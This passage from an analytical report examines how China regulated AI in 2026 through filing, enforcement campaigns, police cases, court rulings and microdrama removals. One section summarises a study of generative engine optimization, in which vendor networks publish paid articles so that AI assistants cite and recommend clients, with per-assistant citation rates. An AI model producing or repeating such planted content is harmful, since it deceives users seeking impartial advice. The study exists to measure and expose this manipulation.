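| Police cases | People who make or spread false material | After publication |
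| Court rulings | Harm to a person or business that sues | After the harm |

Filing is arguably the main instrument for AI services themselves, because providers must complete it and the security assessment before launch. Zhang regards this as a licensing requirement and wrote in 2024 that no other country had one for such services. According to Singer and Sheehan, specialist CAC teams audit the models, focusing strongly on whether they give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Regulators can therefore keep a product off the market until its developer changes it, and campaigns give them no comparable power.

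Filings have grown quickly. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, about 300 in all. The share of the national total that Beijing reports for its own models implies nearly 700 nationwide by 2026, if the two counts cover the same thing. Officials can also enforce the requirement without a campaign. Zhang notes that in summer 2023, shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

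But filing does nothing about developers who never apply, so the CAC put unfiled models first on its 2026 target list. Regulators also learn little from a filing about what users later do with an approved tool. For one type of service, AI companions, they have started to repeat the check after launch. Under measures in force since July 2026, providers must submit a new safety assessment after a major technical change, or when they pass a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Legal 500.

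Penalties under standing rules apply all year, but the AI rules contain few sanctions of their own. Officials punish violations of the generative AI measures under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical and safety supervision, but it doesn't set detailed duties for companies, so on its own it gives officials little new to punish.

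The ByteDance warnings of April 2026 show that the CAC can act against a large company outside a campaign. Other agencies also act outside campaigns. In 2026 the market regulator publicised cases against businesses that had used DeepSeek's name without permission or advertised a "ChatGPT Chinese Version". According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the regulator also shares responsibility with the CAC for a rule, in force since February 2026, that requires sellers to keep AI-generated presenters labelled throughout a livestream.

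This work is sometimes hard to separate from campaigns, because agencies other than the CAC run them too. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, lists the industry ministry, the police ministry, the central bank and the market regulator among the agencies behind recent enforcement drives on digital matters, including generative AI.

The police drive, "Clean Internet", targets people more than products. On 24 November 2026 the police ministry published ten cases of AI-generated rumours, and Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes six of them. A user named Ma had faked the collapse of a glass-bottomed bridge in Zhangjiajie, and another, Han, had posted fake pictures and videos of himself in police uniform. Police took "criminal compulsory measures" against both, which are steps such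 as detention or bail during an investigation, not convictions. The other four received administrative penalties for made-up stories, such as a factory making toxic artificial rice and a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan.

All six were individuals, and the report mentions no action against the companies whose tools they used. The ministry chose the cases as warnings, so they don't show how often police act. They do show a limit on the CAC's power, since it can have a platform close Ma's account but must leave a criminal investigation to the police. "Clean Internet" is itself a campaign, so it could fairly count as evidence that campaigns are the main instrument.

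Courts handle other problems and can decide who is liable to whom. Legal 500 summarises several rulings. The Beijing Internet Court found that an AI companion app had infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission. In a case about the cartoon hero Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. In China's first case on AI "hallucination" (false statements that a model presents as fact), the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product. A provider is therefore liable only if it was at fault, for example because it failed to take reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

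Companies can learn from these rulings how much care the law expects and why, whereas CAC bulletins rarely include reasons. But a court case needs a claimant, and nobody in particular can sue over a flood of near-identical AI articles. Campaigns and platforms' everyday moderation matter most for that kind of content. The campaigns may not account for most of this enforcement, judging by how many accounts officials and platforms had already penalised over missing labels before the 2026 AI campaign.

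### The missing AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan report that the leadership put its plans for one on hold after ChatGPT's release, when growth took priority, and kept adding to its separate regulations. In June 2025, according to HSF Kramer, representatives from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, proposed a law that would classify AI risks and set out duties covering AI from development to use.

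The legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. The plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 8 May 2026 went further and called for "accelerating" comprehensive legislation. But Legal 500 reports that the government had published no official draft by mid-2026.

Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal force. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law prefer duties that increase with risk, closer supervision of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. The first proposal would change the present system more, because the new regulator would take over work that the CAC now coordinates among many agencies.

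## What the campaigns change and what they miss

The CAC judges its campaigns mainly by what officials and platforms remove. By that measure, the 2026 AI campaign was much larger than the 2025 one. In the first phase, officials dealt with about three times as many AI products per day in 2026 as in 2025, and about five times as many items and accounts per day. These figures don't show whether people in China saw harmful AI content less often afterwards.

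### Why the totals are hard to interpret

Removals can rise because people break the rules more often, officials look harder, or the rules change. All three probably contributed to the rise between the two campaigns. AI content grew, the later campaign had new targets, and detailed labelling rules took effect in between. The labelling rules are one reason to agree with The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) that the regulatory environment was "materially different".

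Separating these causes would require the total number of violations, or the share of posts in a random sample that broke the rules before and after each campaign, and the CAC has published neither.

The two phases of 2026 show how much the totals depend on what officials target. The CAC counted over four-fifths fewer products in its September bulletin than in July, but nearly twice as many accounts. Officials had turned from tools to posts; it is unlikely that unsafe AI products had disappeared over the summer. The CAC also described the product count differently. In July it listed AI agents among the products, but in September it named only websites and apps.

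The CAC's campaign to protect minors overlapped with the second phase. According to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026), a machine-written database entry, the minors' campaign covered "toxic animations" made with AI. The CAC's September bulletin on the AI campaign also cites such animations as an example. It is unclear whether these videos count toward one campaign's total, the other's, or both.

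### Nearly half a million microdramas

Microdramas, short serialised shows made mainly for phone screens, are a useful comparison because the broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), has published figures for production and removals. On 1 December 2026 the NRTA announced a special campaign against vulgar and formulaic microdramas, according to Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026).

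The NRTA also said that it and the provincial authorities had already removed 195,000 "harmful" and "vulgar" dramas and 280,000 "formulaic" ones in 2026, a total of 475,000 (Sixth Tone, *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos*, 2026). *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) presents these removals as part of the new campaign, but they took place over the course of the year.

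Producers released 490,000 microdramas in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, and more than 90% of the new ones were AI-generated. The total was 430,000 at the end of August, according to *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (Chen, 2026), so about 60,000 came out in September alone, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

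The removals cover a longer period than the releases and may include older dramas, so the similar totals don't mean that officials removed almost everything. The figures show how quickly AI has increased the amount of material regulators must handle, and why a great deal may remain online even after many removals.

The two agencies' work overlaps. The NRTA removed 42,000 pieces of content that used people's faces or voices without permission, a type of content the CAC's AI campaign also targeted. The CAC's July campaign on minors covered mass-produced AI dramas too. Adding the two regulators' totals could therefore count the same video twice.

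### A study of paid articles for AI assistants

The best outside measurement is of generative engine optimization (GEO), which the CAC made a target in April 2026. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for AI assistants to find and repeat.

Researchers first paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts posted them. They then looked up the other clients those accounts promoted, searched for more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed at least one sign of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing titles with other accounts, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They identified and analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with 466,357 apparently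 paid articles, or "placements".

The number of placements is an estimate. The researchers know that the two articles they ordered were paid for, but they inferred the rest from titles, account histories and a text classifier. A human reviewer agreed with their labels for 89% of a sample of 153 articles. The count may also leave out some placements, because their search missed part of the network.

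Most placements advertise ordinary products such as skincare, bicycles and liver tablets, often in a ranking with the client at the top. The typical Bilibili account posting them has nine followers, but this hardly matters to the vendor because the articles only have to reach AI assistants that search the web.

China's state broadcaster exposed this trade on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer-rights programme, which showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The CAC's campaign began about six weeks later. Yet the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast.

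The articles' titles changed after the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its main example. Ranking-style titles fell from 50% of Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best, rose from 14% to 22%. Among 135 accounts active both before and after the broadcast, the share of rankings fell less, from 54% to 40%.

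One client, a bicycle brand, moved away from rankings much later. Accounts promoting it had called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", and they kept publishing rankings through the summer. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 placements were not rankings. Many said that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then gave what they claimed was the brand's real position. Most of the accounts that posted these articles had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

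The change coincided with the CAC's bulletin of 2 September. Tang and colleagues warn that they cannot link the two events, and that titles alone don't show whether vendors were evading enforcement or clients wanted something different. Although the study describes the bulletin as naming malicious GEO marketing, the text that Xinhua published mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning, which is another reason to doubt the link. The CAC had named both in its April notice.

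In October the researchers asked nine AI assistants buyers' questions and checked where the cited pages came from. Their strict measure counts only pages by accounts in the network. The extended measure adds apparent copies on other sites, and the broad measure adds any page that names the client, including genuine news coverage.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
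| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

All nine assistants cited pages that might come from the network, though ChatGPT did so only on the broad measure. Baidu's Wenxin had the highest share on every measure. It took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

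In its September bulletin, the CAC had credited Baidu's chatbot and others with strict checks on their source data. Checks on training data would not necessarily catch a misleading page that an assistant finds on the web while answering a question. The CAC covered this weakness in its April notice, where it objected to assistants that failed to cross-check the sources they cited.

The researchers did not run the same test before the campaign, so the results show that the practice survived but not whether it became less common. They also worked from the United States and could not test ByteDance's assistant Doubao. The citations do not prove that the placements work. Assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and leading competitors in 68%, and clients with more placements did not appear more often.

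The study suggests that penalising individual accounts is a weak remedy. Vendors replace accounts regularly. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56% had published no placement in the sixty days before the researchers collected their final data in October 2026. A vendor gives up little by losing an account with nine followers. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators pursue the agencies and their pools of accounts. Jiangsu's cyberspace office opened a channel for reports of data poisoning, according to Xinhua, but the CAC mentions no penalty against a GEO agency in either of its 2026 bulletins.

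### How much AI content carries a label

Labelling should be easier to measure, because researchers can collect posts they know are AI-generated and count how many have a label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, reviews several such audits of platforms outside China. In one from 2025, Kuipers found platform labels on 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos that had AI hashtags. Uploaders had added most of these labels themselves.

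A search of research preprints found no similar audit of Chinese platforms since the labelling rules took effect in September 2025, although Chinese-language publications may contain one. Results from foreign platforms are a poor substitute because Chinese law requires platforms to check for hidden marks and label suspected AI content.

The enforcement figures show only that violations continued after the rules took effect. The accounts that officials penalised in February 2026, five months later, could be a small or large share of those breaking the rules, depending on how much unlabelled content the platforms missed.

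### Do the problems return after a campaign?

One objection to campaigns is that platforms clean up while officials are watching and then relax. Repeated campaigns against microdramas offer some support for this. *‘Distorted views’* (Li, 2026) reports that China began a two-month campaign against violent, sexual and "wealth-flaunting" dramas in June 2026. New rules on content review, AI labelling and recommendation algorithms followed on 1 September. By December the NRTA was starting another campaign with many of the same targets.

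Supporters can answer that repeated campaigns push platforms to build lasting controls. The CAC says that the app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo now have strict entry rules for developers and recheck apps already on sale. If those checks continue, they will catch violations long after the campaign ends. OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), another machine-written entry, describes mass deletions and account bans by WeChat, Douyin and Toutiao in early April, between the Spring Festival campaign and that year's AI campaign. But the Spring Festival campaign had only recently ended, so this is weak evidence that the platforms would have acted without pressure.

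The return of the microdramas isn't clear evidence of relapse either. About fifteen times as many dramas came out as in the previous year, so officials may have been dealing mostly with new material. An audit several months after a campaign would help settle the question, especially if it checked the same platforms and used the same definitions.

Some of the NRTA's December measures may last longer than deletions because they change how platforms make money. Platforms have until the end of 2026 to stop paying people to watch dramas, and they can no longer let their algorithms favour certain stock plots. Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent whom Landymore quotes, sees this as moving beyond content to how platforms profit from users' screen time.

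### Vague targets and excessive removals

Broad targets such as "digital swill" and "formulaic" drama create a different problem, because identifying them takes judgement, while a platform can simply check whether a video has a label. The NRTA wants far fewer stories about domineering chief executives, rebirth, revenge and time travel, although none of these subjects is harmful in itself.

In Lu and Jiang (2026), *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing*, the Beijing lawyer Guo Xiaowei says that a wealthy character doesn't prove that a drama promotes materialism, and that a decision to remove a drama should identify the scenes and the rule they break. These details would also give producers something specific to challenge.

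*China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) describes penalties that the CAC announced in June 2026 for AI-generated military content. To attract followers, one account had invented a story about a pregnant woman whose husband died on a military mission. Other accounts had mocked public figures connected with the military. The CAC treated both kinds of content as damaging to the military's image, although the first involved deception and the second may have included satire.

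The argument for broad wording is that officials can respond to new techniques before lawmakers write detailed rules. This is a good reason to target GEO or AI agents that steal account keys, both of which the CAC described fairly precisely in its April notice, but a weaker reason to remove a video for muddled logic.

Platforms also have an incentive to remove too much. In its notice, the CAC threatened penalties for violations but set none for removing lawful posts. Neither of its 2026 bulletins gives the number of successful appeals or restored posts, so the extent of over-removal is unknown.

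### Content and dangerous capabilities

The campaigns can also seem too narrow. Officials focus much of their effort on what people post, but some of the most serious risks come from what AI models can do, such as helping an attacker break into computer systems.

The CAC partly addressed this in 2026 with targets covering model safeguards, training data, cyberattacks and open-source communities. These checks cover more of how developers build and protect their systems than a search for offensive videos does.

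But much of what the CAC calls safety is still content control. The April notice, in GMTEight's translation, does not mention help with biological or chemical weapons, or models that evade human control. In the first phase, officials reported removing nine open-source datasets and more than six million items of content. One dataset can matter far more than one post, so these numbers don't measure the relative importance of the work. The CAC has not published any tests showing that the models became safer.

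Campaigns also come too late for some of these risks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the files that allow others to run it, officials can remove the download page but cannot recall every copy. Testing models before release would address this better, and China could add such tests to its existing security assessment for public AI services.
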